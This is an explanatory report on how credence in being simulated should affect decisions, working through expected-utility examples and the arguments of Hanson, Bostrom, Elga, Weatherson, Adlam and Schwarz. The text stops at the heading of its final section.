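# Decision-making when payoffs depend on beliefs about being simulated

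## Three ways a payoff can depend on a belief about being simulated

Decision theory studies how people should choose when they do not know every fact that affects the result. One such fact may be whether they live in a simulation, a computed world whose inhabitants have experiences and cannot tell that it is computed. The simulator, whoever runs the simulation, can control what happens to the people in it, including how long they exist. A person who thinks she may be simulated can therefore ask whether that possibility should change what she does.

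Ruth, a hypothetical forty-year-old, can put her spare money into a pension or spend it on a long trip. Her credence that she is simulated, meaning her degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.1. She assumes that if she is simulated, her world will stop well before she retires. The economist Robin Hanson (2001) uses much the same example in *How To Live In A Simulation*, where he says that people who knew they were in a short simulation would have less motive to save because they would never retire.

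To compare her options Ruth needs utilities, numbers for how good each outcome would be by her own lights. Let the pension be worth 100 if she lives to draw it and 0 if she does not, and let the trip be worth 60 either way. The expected utility of an option is the value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability, added up. With p for her credence that she is simulated, the value of an act a is:

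p·U(a, simulated) + (1 − p)·U(a, not simulated)

The pension's expected value is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 100 = 90 and the trip's is 60, so Ruth should save. Her doubt lowers the pension's expected value by 10 points but doesn't change the decision. The two options would be equally good if she were 40% confident of being simulated, since 100(1 − p) = 60 when p = 0.4.

The doubt may also make no difference to the decision. If Ruth expected a simulated life to last as long as an ordinary one, and cared no less about it, the pension would be worth 100 and the trip 60 in both columns, and p would cancel. As Hanson points out, the possibility of being simulated should influence a decision only to the extent that the act has different consequences in a simulation and the person cares about those consequences.

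### Where the belief enters the sum

In the pension example, Ruth's belief about being simulated only supplies the weight p and does not affect what the pension pays. This report calls such cases *belief as weight*. They include cases where a simulator rewards or punishes conduct. Hanson imagines simulators who like to play a moral god, and who punish and reward people for how they have lived. Ruth would include such a reward in U(a, simulated) for the acts that earn it, and her belief would still count only as a weight, because the simulator rewards her conduct.

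Suppose instead that the simulator pays 200 to any inhabitant who is at least 50% confident of being simulated, whatever she does with her money. This payoff is belief-dependent, because its value to Ruth varies with what she believes and not only with what she does. Her utility function therefore needs another argument, c, for the credence she ends up holding. We call this *rewarded belief*, and the term also covers penalties.

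Hanson's essay describes a penalty of this sort that doesn't require anyone to judge the inhabitants. Simulators might tend to end a simulation once enough of its inhabitants become confident enough that they live in one, so inhabitants who want long lives would have a reason to keep that confidence low. Hanson adds that if the real history behind the simulation included many people who said they were probably simulated, a similar number inside should do no harm, and too few might even be a problem. The penalty depends mostly on what the population believes, since one person's opinion hardly changes the count.

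The symbols p and c both stand for Ruth's credence that she is simulated, but they should be kept separate because p is the credence she uses to judge the offer and c is the credence the offer rewards. At her present credence of 10%, the prize for becoming a believer is worth 0.1 × 200 = 20. If she first talks herself up to 50% and then does the calculation, it is worth 0.5 × 200 = 100. This figure is higher only because she has already accepted the conclusion it was meant to support, since the prize is the same and she has learned nothing about her world.

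In the third case, *shifting odds*, a person's choice or belief changes the probability she should assign to being simulated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, and concludes that he should not study. The entry explains that he cannot use the same probability of passing for both options, because studying raises it. Something similar can happen with simulations. Suppose Ruth is considering spending her money on a project that will run simulations of people like her. If people in her position generally go ahead with such projects, then simulated people like her are common, and she is more likely to be one of them. Her own decision to go ahead is some evidence that they do. Her beliefs can also be evidence. If simulators mostly recreate people who are convinced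 that they are simulated, then Ruth's own conviction is weak evidence that she is simulated.

| Case | What the belief does | Value of act a |
|---|---|---|
| Belief as weight | Sets how much the simulated outcomes count | p·U(a, simulated) + (1 − p)·U(a, not simulated) |
| Rewarded belief | Also earns a payment or a penalty | p·U(a, c, simulated) + (1 − p)·U(a, c, not simulated) |
| Shifting odds | The belief or the act changes the probability of being simulated | p(a, c)·U(a, simulated) + (1 − p(a, c))·U(a, not simulated) |

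A single situation can combine these. For example, if a simulator pays believers and prefers to simulate people who would believe for pay, both the utilities and the probabilities depend on c.

### Not knowing who or when one is

So far p has looked like an ordinary probability, such as the chance of rain, but part of it concerns one's own position in the world rather than what the world is like. Philosophers call beliefs of this kind self-locating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) illustrates them with cases from the philosopher John Perry. In one, a professor wants to be on time for a department meeting that he knows starts at noon. At noon he is still sitting in his office, and he gets up only when he comes to believe that the meeting starts *now*. In another, a man with amnesia is lost in the Stanford library. He reads a biography of himself and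 a detailed account of the library, but he still does not know who or where he is.

Philosophers represent beliefs like these with centered worlds. A possible world is a complete way for things to be, and a centered world is a possible world together with a time and a person, which mark a position in it. The professor at five to twelve and the professor at noon are the same person in the same world at different times. *What Are Centered Worlds?* (Liao 2012) raises a problem for the notion and argues that the conception usually credited to David Lewis was not his. A world, a time and a person are enough to fix a position except in unusual science-fiction examples. Simulation cases may be among these exceptions, but the three are enough for Ruth's case.

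Ruth might be simulated in two ways. Her whole world, including everyone she knows, might be a simulation, in which case she is missing a fact about what the world is like. Or the world might contain both an ordinary Ruth and a simulated copy with exactly the same experiences. She could then know everything about the world, including that both of them exist, and still not know which one she is. Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* argues for a sharp distinction between ordinary sceptical hypotheses and self-locating ones like the second. Its villain, safe in a base on the moon, learns that someone has made a duplicate of him and has to decide how seriously to take the possibility that he is the duplicate.

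Ruth's p is the sum of the two. She might give 4% to worlds in which everyone is simulated and 12% to worlds that contain an original Ruth and one simulated copy. If she splits the 12% evenly between being the original and being the copy, her p is 4% + 6% = 10%. Whether she should split it evenly is disputed, and a different split would change her p without changing her view of what the world contains.

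Lewis thought that decision theory needed almost no change to handle self-locating beliefs. An agent assigns credences and utilities to centered worlds instead of worlds, and the rest of the theory stays the same. He seems to have been right about a single choice at a single moment, since the formula for Ruth's pension works the same way however she arrived at p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy locates the difficulty in how such beliefs change over time. Under conditionalization, the standard rule for learning from evidence, an agent becomes certain of what she learns and stays certain. That works for a fact like the atomic number of lead, but the professor was certain at half past eleven that it was not yet noon, and under the rule he could never come to think that noon had arrived. Philosophers have proposed several repairs but have not settled on one.

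### Acts that are only symptoms

In the simulation project example, Ruth's decision to go ahead raised the probability that she is simulated. The decision is at most evidence that she is simulated. It can't have caused it, because she was already either simulated or not when she decided. Decision theorists disagree about whether evidence of this kind should count for or against an act, and a medical example shows the disagreement more simply.

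Suppose people who take a certain tablet every day get a certain disease less often than people who do not. In a case of this form discussed by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, this is because people who care about their health are more likely to take the substance and less likely to fall ill. Suppose that this is the whole explanation and that the tablet itself does nothing. Suppose also that 10% of those who take the tablet fall ill, compared with 30% of those who do not, and that the disease has a disutility of 100 and the nuisance of taking the tablet has a disutility of 5.

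A person following evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that would be the best news to learn they had taken. They calculate each act's expected payoff using the probability of illness *given* that act. Taking the tablet has an expected payoff of −(0.1 × 100) − 5 = −15, and leaving it has an expected payoff of −(0.3 × 100) = −30, so a person who applies EDT in this simple way takes the tablet.

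Under causal decision theory (CDT), a person should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. The tablet has no effect on the disease, so her chance of illness, q, is the same whether or not she takes it. Taking the tablet has an expected payoff of −100q − 5, and leaving it has an expected payoff of −100q. Leaving it is better by 5 for every value of q, so under CDT she should leave it.

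*Egan and Agents*, which defends EDT, grants that philosophers usually take medical cases like this one to show that CDT is the better theory. Defenders of EDT reply that a person normally has some idea of how much she cares about her health. Once she knows that, taking the tablet gives her no further evidence about her chance of illness, so the 10% and 30% figures no longer apply to her, and EDT, like CDT, recommends not taking it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this reply to Ellery Eells, among others. It is a good reply for people who know themselves well, but it is less clear that it helps with simulations, because Ruth cannot learn by introspection whether she is simulated.

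Schwarz also reports a suggestion by the philosophers Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour that the two camps agree about rational choice but disagree about whether to regard an act as an intervention, something that breaks into the usual chain of causes from outside. If a researcher pays people to take the tablet, their taking it no longer indicates that they are careful. Someone who thinks of her own choices as interventions will get CDT's answer from EDT's formula.

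A further approach is to evaluate rules instead of single acts. An ex ante policy is the rule one would choose in advance, before knowing which situation one is in. For the tablet as described, a rule of taking it would cost 5 and prevent nothing, so judging the rule by its effects gives the same answer as CDT. The answers differ if an insurer interviews applicants in January, accurately judges whether each is the sort of person who will take the tablet in June, and gives those who will a discount worth 20. In January, the best rule to have is then to take the tablet, for a net gain of 15. By June, the insurer has already fixed the premium, so under CDT the best act is to skip the tablet and save the 5.

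Under CDT, it may be rational to cultivate a disposition to do something that is irrational when the time comes. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes this position for Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has either filled a box or left it empty before the choice. Someone who follows the ex ante policy does not judge the disposition and the act separately, and later acts as she would have wanted to beforehand. This approach has a further appeal for a person who may have copies, because a rule she chooses before she knows which copy she is determines what all of them will do.

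Under these definitions, the basic formula is a causal calculation because it uses one fixed p for every act. Brian Skyrms and David Lewis both formulated CDT as an average over facts that the agent cannot influence, with the same probabilities for every act, and whether Ruth is simulated is such a fact. An evidential calculation would replace p with p(a). This makes no difference for the pension, because saving for retirement gives Ruth no evidence about whether she is simulated, but it could determine the answer for the simulation project.

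Ruth can calculate a number for any of these choices, but that number may not be a reason to act. Belief as weight requires grounds for p, which Nick Bostrom tries to provide in his simulation argument by comparing how many people with experiences like ours would be simulated with how many would not. Rewarded belief shares a difficulty with Pascal's Wager, the argument that one should believe in God for the sake of the reward. A reward can make a belief worth having without making it any more likely to be true. With shifting odds, the soundness of the calculation depends on whether Ruth should choose an act because it would be good news.

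## How confident to be that you are simulated

Ruth's credence of 10% was an assumption. The best-known attempt to justify such a figure is Bostrom's (2003) argument in *The Philosophical Quarterly*. A civilization with far more computing power than ours might run ancestor-simulations, which simulate people like its own forebears in enough detail for them to have experiences. If such civilizations ran a great many of these simulations, most people with experiences like ours would be simulated.

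Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true. As *The simulation argument* (2009) restates them, either almost all civilizations at our stage die out before they reach technological maturity, or almost all mature civilizations lose interest in running ancestor-simulations, or almost all people with our sorts of experiences are simulated. The reasoning behind this list is a piece of arithmetic:

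f_sim = f_p·f_I·N_I / (f_p·f_I·N_I + 1)

- f_sim is the share of people with experiences like ours who are simulated.
- f_p is the share of civilizations at our stage that reach technological maturity.
- f_I is the share of mature civilizations that are interested in running ancestor-simulations.
- N_I is the average number of ancestor-simulations that an interested civilization runs.

The product f_p·f_I·N_I is the average number of simulated histories per civilization, and the 1 in the denominator is each civilization's own unsimulated history. Suppose one civilization in a hundred matures, one in a hundred of those is interested in running simulations, and each interested one runs a million. The product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 100, so f_sim is 100/101, or about 0.99. Bostrom thinks N_I could be enormous. If so, f_p is close to 0, f_I is close to 0, or f_sim is close to 1, and these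 are his three alternatives.

Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011), in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, identified a flaw in this reasoning. The formula counts histories, but the conclusion is about people, and some histories contain far more people than others. If there were ten civilizations, for example, nine might mature after 100 billion people had lived in each, and each of those nine might then run 1,000 simulations of its own past. The tenth might never mature but last so long that 10,000 trillion people live in it. The formula would give a simulated fraction of 900/901, or 99.9%. But there would be 900 trillion simulated people and slightly more than 10,000 trillion unsimulated ones, so only about 8% of people would be simulated.

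Bostrom and Kulczycki offer two patches that keep the original conclusion. One adds the assumption that the period before maturity does not differ vastly in length between civilizations, which rules out my tenth civilization's enormous population. The other uses what we know about our own place in history. People who live late in the tenth civilization know it, so their experiences are not like ours and we should not count them. If we count only the first 100 billion people of every history, 900 trillion are simulated and 1 trillion are not, so the simulated share is back to 99.9%. *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments* argues that both patched versions still contain errors, found in an attempt to formalize them, and that the repaired arguments are much less impressive than they first appeared.

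### From a share of people to a credence

Suppose Ruth knows that 99% of people with experiences like hers are simulated. It seems natural for her to be 99% confident that she is simulated. Similarly, if 30% of the population carried a gene with no noticeable effects, and she had never been tested for it, it would be sensible for her to be 30% confident that she carried it. Bostrom relies on a principle of this kind when reasoning about simulations.

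Ruth does not know f_sim, so she must average over the possibilities. Suppose she assigns 45% to early extinction, 45% to a general loss of interest and 10% to a world in which nearly everyone like her is simulated. Her credence that she is simulated is then roughly 10%. This is compatible with Bostrom's argument, which only rules out rejecting all three alternatives at once. Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, reports that Bostrom's own credence is on the order of 20%, and at that level Ruth would still save for her pension. The philosopher David Chalmers puts his own credence above 25%.

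Thomas, in *Simulation expectation*, argues for the much stronger claim that one is far more likely to be a simulated person than an unsimulated one. He points out that Bostrom's argument is not an argument for this. Thomas gets the stronger conclusion by holding fixed how likely simulations are if one is unsimulated, and a rough calculation shows the difference this makes. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 1% chance that a million simulated histories exist and a 99% chance that none do. If she divides the 1% among the histories, her credence that she is simulated is about 1%. But suppose she means that, *if* she is unsimulated, there is a 1% chance that her civilization will produce a million simulations. Then she must be a million times as likely to be in one of those simulations as in the original history that produced them. The odds that she is simulated are 1,000,000 to 100, and her credence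 rises to 99.99%.

Ruth can avoid this result by revising the 1%. She arrived at that number while treating her own history as unsimulated, and had not noticed what followed from it. Any credence she gives to "we are the originals, and a million simulations will follow" commits her to a million times as much credence in being simulated. Once she sees this, she may decide that 1% was too high. The probability calculus does not require her to keep that number and give up her confidence that she is unsimulated.

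These calculations all assume that someone who cannot tell which of several people they are should divide their credence evenly among the possibilities. Elga defends a precise version of that assumption, and his example also shows what can depend on it.

### Dr. Evil's choice

Dr. Evil, in his impregnable battlestation on the moon, is about to launch a bomb that will destroy the Earth. He receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force (PDF), which he knows never sends false or misleading messages. The PDF tells him that it has created a duplicate of him, called Dup, in a replica of the battlestation in its laboratory. Dup's experiences are always indistinguishable from Dr. Evil's, so Dup is reading the same message. If Dup does what would amount to deactivating the battlestation and surrendering within ten minutes, the PDF will treat him well, and otherwise it will torture him.

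Let p be his credence that he is Dup, T the harm of the torture and V the value to him of his plan. Surrendering costs him V if he is Dr. Evil and nothing if he is Dup. Refusing costs him T if he is Dup and nothing if he is Dr. Evil. He should therefore surrender if:

p·T > (1 − p)·V

If the torture is as bad as losing 100 and the plan is worth 60, he should surrender when p is above 60/160, or 37.5%. If p is one half, the expected loss is 50 from refusing and 30 from surrendering, so he should surrender.

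Elga thinks it would be a mistake for Dr. Evil to resolve, before the message comes, to stay sure of who he is even if someone duplicates him. Dr. Evil might make this resolution because he is sure who he is at the time and does not care what happens to duplicates, so it would not matter to him that a duplicate would be just as sure and wrong. But once he has read the message, he knows that two people are in exactly his present state of mind, with the same memories of growing up as a young evil mastermind, and that for one of them those memories are misleading. His lack of concern for duplicates does not help him then, because he may be the duplicate, in which case he would be the one tortured.

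Elga compares him with O'Leary, a man locked in the trunk of his car who knows he will wake briefly at one o'clock and again at two, by which time he will have forgotten the first waking. When O'Leary wakes, he remembers no earlier waking that night. Normally that would be a good reason to think there was none, but he knows he would remember none at two o'clock either. So he should be unsure of the time, however clear his memory seems.

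Elga admits he is somewhat uncomfortable with where this leads. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling the battlestation with brains in vats, each with experiences matching his and each due to be tortured if it surrendered. With 300 brains, he might be any of 302 people. Surrendering would bring torture in 300 of those cases and refusing in only one, so he should refuse. The PDF could respond with thousands of brains of its own, and Dr. Evil with millions. One could object that Dr. Evil knows about his 300 brains only because he remembers installing them, so if he trusts this memory, he must be the man who installed them. Elga replies that he can trust the memory as a record of what happened to Dr. Evil without trusting that it happened to *him*.

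### Elga's proof of equal credence

Elga's indifference principle says that if you are unsure which of two situations you are in, you should be exactly 50% confident of each, provided that both belong to the same possible world and feel the same from the inside. Being unsure does not by itself require an even split. Elga argues for the principle with the example of Al, who goes to sleep knowing that researchers will duplicate him overnight. In the morning, Al and the duplicate wake in indistinguishable states.

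Elga adds a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads. The researchers toss it while Al sleeps and then duplicate him whatever the result. On waking he might be in any of four situations, since the coin may have landed either way and he may be either person. Elga makes three claims about what his credences should then be:

1. His credence in heads should be 10%.
2. On the supposition that he is Al, his credence in heads should still be 10%, because the toss made no difference to the duplication.
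3. On the supposition that *either* the coin landed heads and he is Al *or* it landed tails and he is the duplicate, his credence in heads should again be 10%.

"Tails and Al" must be nine times as likely as "heads and Al" by claim 2, and so must "tails and duplicate" by claim 3. The two tails situations are therefore equally likely, and since claim 1 gives tails a total probability of 90%, each has a probability of 45%. "Heads and Al" has a ninth of that, 5%, which leaves 5% for "heads and duplicate".

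| | He is Al | He is the duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 5% | 5% |
| Tails | 45% | 45% |

Each column adds up to 50%. The coin had nothing to do with the duplication, so Al should also divide his credence evenly when there is no coin.

The argument depends most on claim 3, which Elga supports with a variant of the story in which the researchers let only one of the two wake. If the coin lands heads, they wake Al and put the duplicate in a coma. If it lands tails, they wake the duplicate and put Al in a coma. Whoever wakes knows that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, which is the supposition in claim 3. Elga says that this person's credence in heads should still be 10%, since he has neither gained nor lost any information about the toss. He can't conclude from his memory of being Al that the coin landed heads, because he knew beforehand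 that someone would wake with exactly those memories whichever way it landed.

Critics have called this circular, and it is easy to see why. Suppose that, in the version where both people wake, Al's credence that he is Al is some number *a*, which we leave open. His credence in heads on the supposition in claim 3 is then:

0.1·a / (0.1·a + 0.9·(1 − a))

This comes to 10%, the figure Elga gives, only if *a* is 0.5. If *a* is 0.9, it comes to 50%. Someone who began by thinking he was probably Al would therefore regard waking up in the coma story as good evidence for heads, and would deny that he had learned nothing about the coin.

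The proof still has some value. The premises of any valid argument together guarantee its conclusion, and claim 3 might be plausible to someone who has no view yet about indifference, since that person could find the coma story clearer than the original one, as Elga does. But the proof gives someone who doubts the even split little reason to accept claim 3. The even split may still be a reasonable default when nothing favours either possibility, which is a weaker claim than the one Elga set out to prove.

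### Is there a right number at all?

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, accepts that Al has no reason to favour one identity over the other, but denies that Al should therefore have a credence of 50% in each. He borrows a distinction between risk and uncertainty from the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes. A roulette player faces risk because she has good grounds for giving each slot the same definite probability, whereas someone wondering about the price of copper in twenty years faces uncertainty because she has no grounds for any definite probability. Weatherson thinks we all start with uncertainty and need evidence to turn it into risk, and that Al's ignorance of who he is does not count as such evidence.

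Weatherson represents uncertainty by a range of probabilities. Al could treat the two possibilities alike by giving each a range from 20% to 80%, and symmetry would not require anything more precise. In the coma story, Al's credence that the coin lands heads starts at exactly 10%. When he wakes, he learns that it landed heads if and only if he is Al, so his credence in heads becomes as vague as his credence that he is Al. Weatherson compares a gambler who rolls a fair die to decide which of six horses to back. A neighbour who knows nothing about horses hears him celebrating a win. She now knows that the die picked the winning horse, so her opinion about how the die landed becomes as vague as her opinion about which horse won. Al may have no reason to move his credence in heads up or down, but Weatherson denies that this is a reason to leave it at 10%.

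Weatherson also argues that indifference breaks down when there might be infinitely many copies. Suppose Dr. Evil makes infinitely many duplicates of a woman called Morgan, makes them all immortal, and wipes their memories every fifty years. Each has two hidden numbers on her, one recording which duplicate she is and the other how many wipes she has had. For any duplicate number, only finitely many wipe numbers are as small and infinitely many are larger, so by indifference she should be certain that her wipe number is larger. But if she starts from the wipe number, the same reasoning makes her certain of the opposite, that her duplicate number is at least as large. Weatherson concedes that the argument is not conclusive, because a defender of indifference can give up countable additivity, the rule that lets probabilities add up over an infinite list, as some probability theorists have wanted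 to do anyway.

A range from 20% to 80% doesn't settle what Dr. Evil should do, because it includes his threshold of 37.5%. At 20%, refusing has an expected loss of 20 and surrendering one of 48, so he should refuse. At 80%, the expected losses are 80 and 12, so he should surrender. He still has to act within ten minutes. Weatherson accepts that ignorance of this kind offers little or no guidance, and Keynes observed that practical people have to decide anyway. If the torture were bad enough to bring the threshold below 20%, Dr. Evil should surrender at every probability in the range, and the dispute between Elga and Weatherson would not affect his decision.

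In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) goes further and argues that rationality does not constrain such credences at all, except perhaps by requiring them to be consistent. She distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about one's position. If she wakes without an alarm and wonders what time it is, some biological process determined when she woke, and a good credence reflects how that process works. But no process determines whether one is Dr. Evil or Dup, since both people exist and nothing assigned anyone to one body rather than the other. She says principles of indifference work for dice and needles when they match the symmetries of the process that produces the outcome, and here there is no such process.

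A common defence of the even split is that copies who bet on it do best as a group. Adlam replies that this only follows if each copy's winnings count equally. She imagines five copies of a person who are given the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, and who each grow to a size proportional to their number. Nothing in their experience distinguishes them, so they must all bet the same way when guessing their own number. To win the most bets, they should all say 1. But if they cared about winnings in proportion to body mass, they should all say 10, because that copy has more than half the total mass. On this view, a person's credences about which copy they are reflect how much they care about each copy. The simulation argument would then show only that people who care equally about all their identical copies should act as if they are probably simulated.

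Adlam also rejects the move from the coma story back to the ordinary duplication. When only one person wakes, the coin settles which one, so 10% is the right credence in heads. But she sees no reason to apply that figure when both wake, since nothing then settles who Al is.

One argument against Adlam starts from the case in which none of the people with Ruth's exact experiences are simulated, so Ruth should be certain that she is not simulated. If one in a thousand of them is simulated, then surely she should be nearly certain. Adlam answers that the certainty in the first case comes from knowing that experiences like Ruth's are incompatible with being simulated, since Ruth could not otherwise know that no such person is simulated. A single simulated match is enough to refute that incompatibility. This answer is consistent, but it implies that Dr. Evil could give no credence to being Dup,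 and that Dup could do the same and then suffer the torture without having made any mistake in reasoning. Dr. Evil also seems to be asking whether *he* is about to be in pain, not whom he cares for.

### Known duplicates and inferred ones

Even if Elga is right, his principle applies only to situations that feel the same within a single possible world. He calls it absurd to claim that all situations that feel the same deserve equal credence. Ruth's life might feel exactly the same in a possible world where she is a lone brain in a vat, but that is a different world, so the principle does not determine how to divide her credence between the two. Elga thinks it reasonable to be biased against hypotheses on which most of what one believes about the world is false. He sees no room for that bias when one is right about what the world contains and uncertain only about one's position in it.

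He illustrates the difference with a story from Hartry Field. A maintenance man is dusting some brains in vats when he notices that their experiences all come from a program labelled "maintenance man dusts brains in vats". If he is confident that some of the brains feel just as he does, he should take seriously the possibility that he is one of them. If there are very many such brains, he should be confident that he is one.

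Elga's principle supports an even split of the 12% that Ruth gave to worlds with one exact copy of her. It does not establish whether 12% was a sensible figure or how likely it is that everyone is simulated.

Bostrom's readers have weaker grounds than Dr. Evil for applying Elga's principle. A reliable source told Dr. Evil that a duplicate existed, while they have to infer that simulated people exist from what they know about computers, brains and the likely future. Dup also matches Dr. Evil exactly, whereas an ancestor-simulation would probably get many details wrong. Suppose Ruth's kitchen ceiling has a crack of a particular shape, and no record of it will survive. If her ordinary picture of the world is correct, no future simulation will contain that crack, and she is the only person who will ever see it. She can then tell which person in that world she is, so Elga's principle does not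 apply.

It would be strange if a crack in the ceiling could settle whether Ruth is simulated, and another argument does not rely on exact copies. A world might contain one unsimulated history and nine simulated ones, with Ruth's kitchen in exactly one of the ten. Before she looks at anything, Ruth seems to have no reason to expect the kitchen in the unsimulated history rather than in any particular simulation. That gives ten equally probable worlds, and she is simulated in nine of them. Seeing the crack does not change these probabilities, because someone sees it in all ten.

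This argument compares different possible worlds, and Elga allows a bias against sceptical hypotheses in such comparisons. But a moderate bias may not be enough to keep Ruth confident that she is unsimulated. If each world with a simulated kitchen is a tenth as likely as the world with an unsimulated one, she should be 47% confident that she is simulated if there are nine simulations, and 99% confident if there are a thousand. To stay confident that she is unsimulated, she needs either a much stronger bias or a low credence that so many simulations exist.

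Birch objects in *On the Simulation Argument and Selective Skepticism* that Bostrom's argument gives no good reason to trust what we have learned about computing while doubting what we have learned about our own physical make-up. The comparison of worlds partly answers this objection, since it keeps the general structure of the world fixed and leaves open only where in it Ruth's experiences occur. But keeping that structure fixed still needs justification, and if Ruth is simulated, her evidence for it comes from inside the simulation.

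### Schwarz's case for a low starting credence

In *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, Schwarz builds his objection on that problem. He says he is moderately confident that he is not simulated. His two premises are that simulation scenarios are less probable than ordinary ones before any evidence comes in, and that his evidence is more likely in an ordinary scenario.

Schwarz defends the low starting credence by comparing simulations to other sceptical scenarios. Some possible worlds match ours exactly until today, after which everything turns into plum jam. They fit all our evidence, and there are at least as many of them as there are worlds that carry on as normal, but nobody should take them seriously. Anyone who learns from experience has to give such worlds a very low probability from the start. Schwarz puts simulations in the same class because they either make our senses deceptive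 or add an unnecessary, hidden outer layer of reality.

Schwarz supports the other premise by suggesting that most programs that produce experiences would produce poorer and more chaotic ones than his. A natural reply is that simulators would want their simulations to be rich and coherent. Schwarz asks why we should assume this, or even that there are simulators, since the computers might have formed by chance. This premise is the weaker of the two, because Bostrom's argument is about civilizations that set out to simulate their ancestors, and their simulations would presumably be coherent.

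Schwarz then explains what he thinks is wrong with the simulation argument by comparing it to the case of Boltzmann brains, which form by random fluctuations of matter and last only briefly. If physics implies that there are many Boltzmann brains with experiences just like his, then by indifference he is probably one of them. But physics as he knows it also includes the fact that he lives on a planet, which is false if he is a Boltzmann brain. He has to give up either his trust in physics or the indifference principle, and he gives up indifference. He treats the simulation argument the same way, because its empirical premise depends on methods that its conclusion gives us reason to distrust.

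Chalmers replies that a simulated person's beliefs about tables and trees can be true, because a simulated tree plays the role in her life that makes something a tree. Her methods for finding out what exists around her would then be fairly reliable, and they might be enough to support the premise about computers. Schwarz is not convinced by this account of trees, but he grants that, if it is right, the argument need not undermine itself. He would still reject the conclusion, because being simulated would mean that our methods for ruling out extra layers of reality had failed. He admits that his case begs the question against someone who believes we are simulated, but he thinks this is the proper way to treat a sceptic.

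That attitude is easier to defend for Ruth than for Dr. Evil. She can dismiss a hidden outer world because nothing in her experience points to one in particular. Dr. Evil has a letter from a source he knows to be reliable, and he can believe it without doubting his physics. If he assigned negligible credence to being Dup merely because Dup's experiences are deceptive, he would be ignoring what he learned from the letter, that a person with exactly his experiences is being deceived.

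## What a chance of being simulated changes in ordinary choices

Dr. Evil takes the possibility of being simulated seriously because someone wrote to tell him about it. Ruth has received no such letter, but she still has to make decisions about her savings, her job and her friends, whatever credence she settles on. Hanson writes for people in her position. He uses the same weighted average that Ruth used for her pension, so the possibility matters wherever a simulation would change an act's results in a way the person cares about. He notes that many observers instead see no implications in the mere possibility when there are no specific clues.

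To get advice from this rule, Hanson needs assumptions about what people want and what simulators are like. He assumes ordinary human preferences: a long life without pain for oneself and others, a good reputation and some influence. He bases his picture of simulators on the simulations people make now. He expects some simulations to be for research but suspects that most would be for stories and entertainment. He admits that the actual mix of purposes will differ from today's in ways nobody foresees.

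If every simulation reproduced all of human history exactly, including its future, people would have almost no reason to act differently. The exceptions would be those who want to influence "real" history or be admired by "real" people, which they could do only through whoever was watching. Most of Hanson's advice therefore depends on simulations being limited, which he expects because simulating more detail takes more resources. He imagines a party at the turn of the millennium, simulated so that one visitor from the future can attend. The simulation might cover only one building for one night, and if the visitor wandered off into the city, the guests might vanish to make room for people in the street. A guest who knew this would try to stop anyone from leaving, and would have little reason to help the poor in Ethiopia, who would not be in the simulation.

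Ruth doesn't know anything that specific. Hanson thinks she can still draw conclusions if the simulations she might be in push her decisions in one direction on average. Whether they do depends on how likely simulators are to have habits opposite to the ones he describes.

### Four recommendations and the simulators they need

Hanson's advice to live more for today assumes that most simulations end before the history they copy would have, but Ruth has some reason to follow it even if she is unsure how long simulations last. Suppose she thinks a simulated world is as likely to last the normal time as to stop before she retires. Her 10% credence that she is simulated then lowers the pension's expected value from 100 to 95, rather than to 90 as it would if she were certain of an early stop. A simulation of normal length leaves the pension's value unchanged, so it does not offset the loss from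 an early stop. To offset that loss, she would need to expect the pension to be worth more than usual in some simulations. If it were worth 200 in half of the simulated worlds and nothing in the other half, its expected value would be 100 again. Simulators might extend people's lives and let them keep their savings, but it is hard to see why Ruth should think this as likely as an early stop.

The advice to care less about distant people works in a similar way. It assumes that simulators save computing power by filling in the background with simple programs or recordings of earlier simulated people, which Hanson compares to film extras. It also assumes that Ruth cares less about such figures than about people with experiences. If distant people in a simulation are as likely to have experiences as not, her 10% credence that she is simulated gives a 5% chance that a donation abroad helps nobody.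 A charity abroad that would otherwise do twice as much good as one in her own street still does 1.9 times as much on average. The advice favours giving locally, but it would rarely change where she sends the money.

Being entertaining helps only if simulators watch for pleasure and keep running the people who amuse them. On that assumption, Hanson recommends being dramatic and keeping famous people happy, in case simulators like to play famous parts and stop when they get bored. He suggests that even martyrdom might help if it made a story that others wanted to simulate again. But simulators might want an accurate record of ordinary life and discard anyone who starts behaving dramatically. If such simulators are equally likely and as much is at stake, drama is as likely to shorten Ruth's life as to lengthen it, so she has no reason to be more or less dramatic than she would otherwise be.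 Hanson gives some support to this opposite assumption when he suggests that simulators may prefer worlds that resemble their recorded history, since a world where many people sought martyrdom would resemble it less.

Ruth has reason to seek out pivotal events only if simulators are more interested in turning points than in everyday life. If they are, she should think it more likely that the events around her are pivotal, and should try to take part in them so that the simulators don't stop simulating her. Even then the advice is shaky, because Hanson warns that a simulation might end soon after the interesting event does. If Ruth joins a historic election campaign to make herself worth simulating, her world may stop on election night. Hanson therefore also suggests trying to keep such events going.

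The advice about the future and distant people is more reliable because it depends on limited simulations requiring fewer resources to run. The other two recommendations depend on the tastes of simulators Ruth knows almost nothing about.

### How large the chance has to be

Even a consideration that points one way may be too weak to matter. Suppose Ruth can give up 100 units of value now and receive 110 later, provided her world lasts that long. Let q be the chance that it ends first. Waiting is better when:

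110(1 − q) > 100

Suppose a person can take 100 now or 110 later, and q is the chance that she is in a simulation that ends before the later payment. To maximize her expected payoff, she should wait if q is below 1/11, or about 9.1%. The later payment is worth 108.9 in expectation when q is 1%, but only 99 when q is 10%, in which case she should take the 100 now.

Here q is her credence that she is simulated multiplied by the chance that a simulated world would stop before she received the later payment. Her 10% credence reverses the choice only if she is nearly certain that a simulated world would stop by then. If half of such worlds would, q is 5%, the later payment is worth 104.5, and she should still wait. The pension remains the better choice for a q of up to 40% because it was worth much more than the trip to begin with.

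### Living with a 1% doubt

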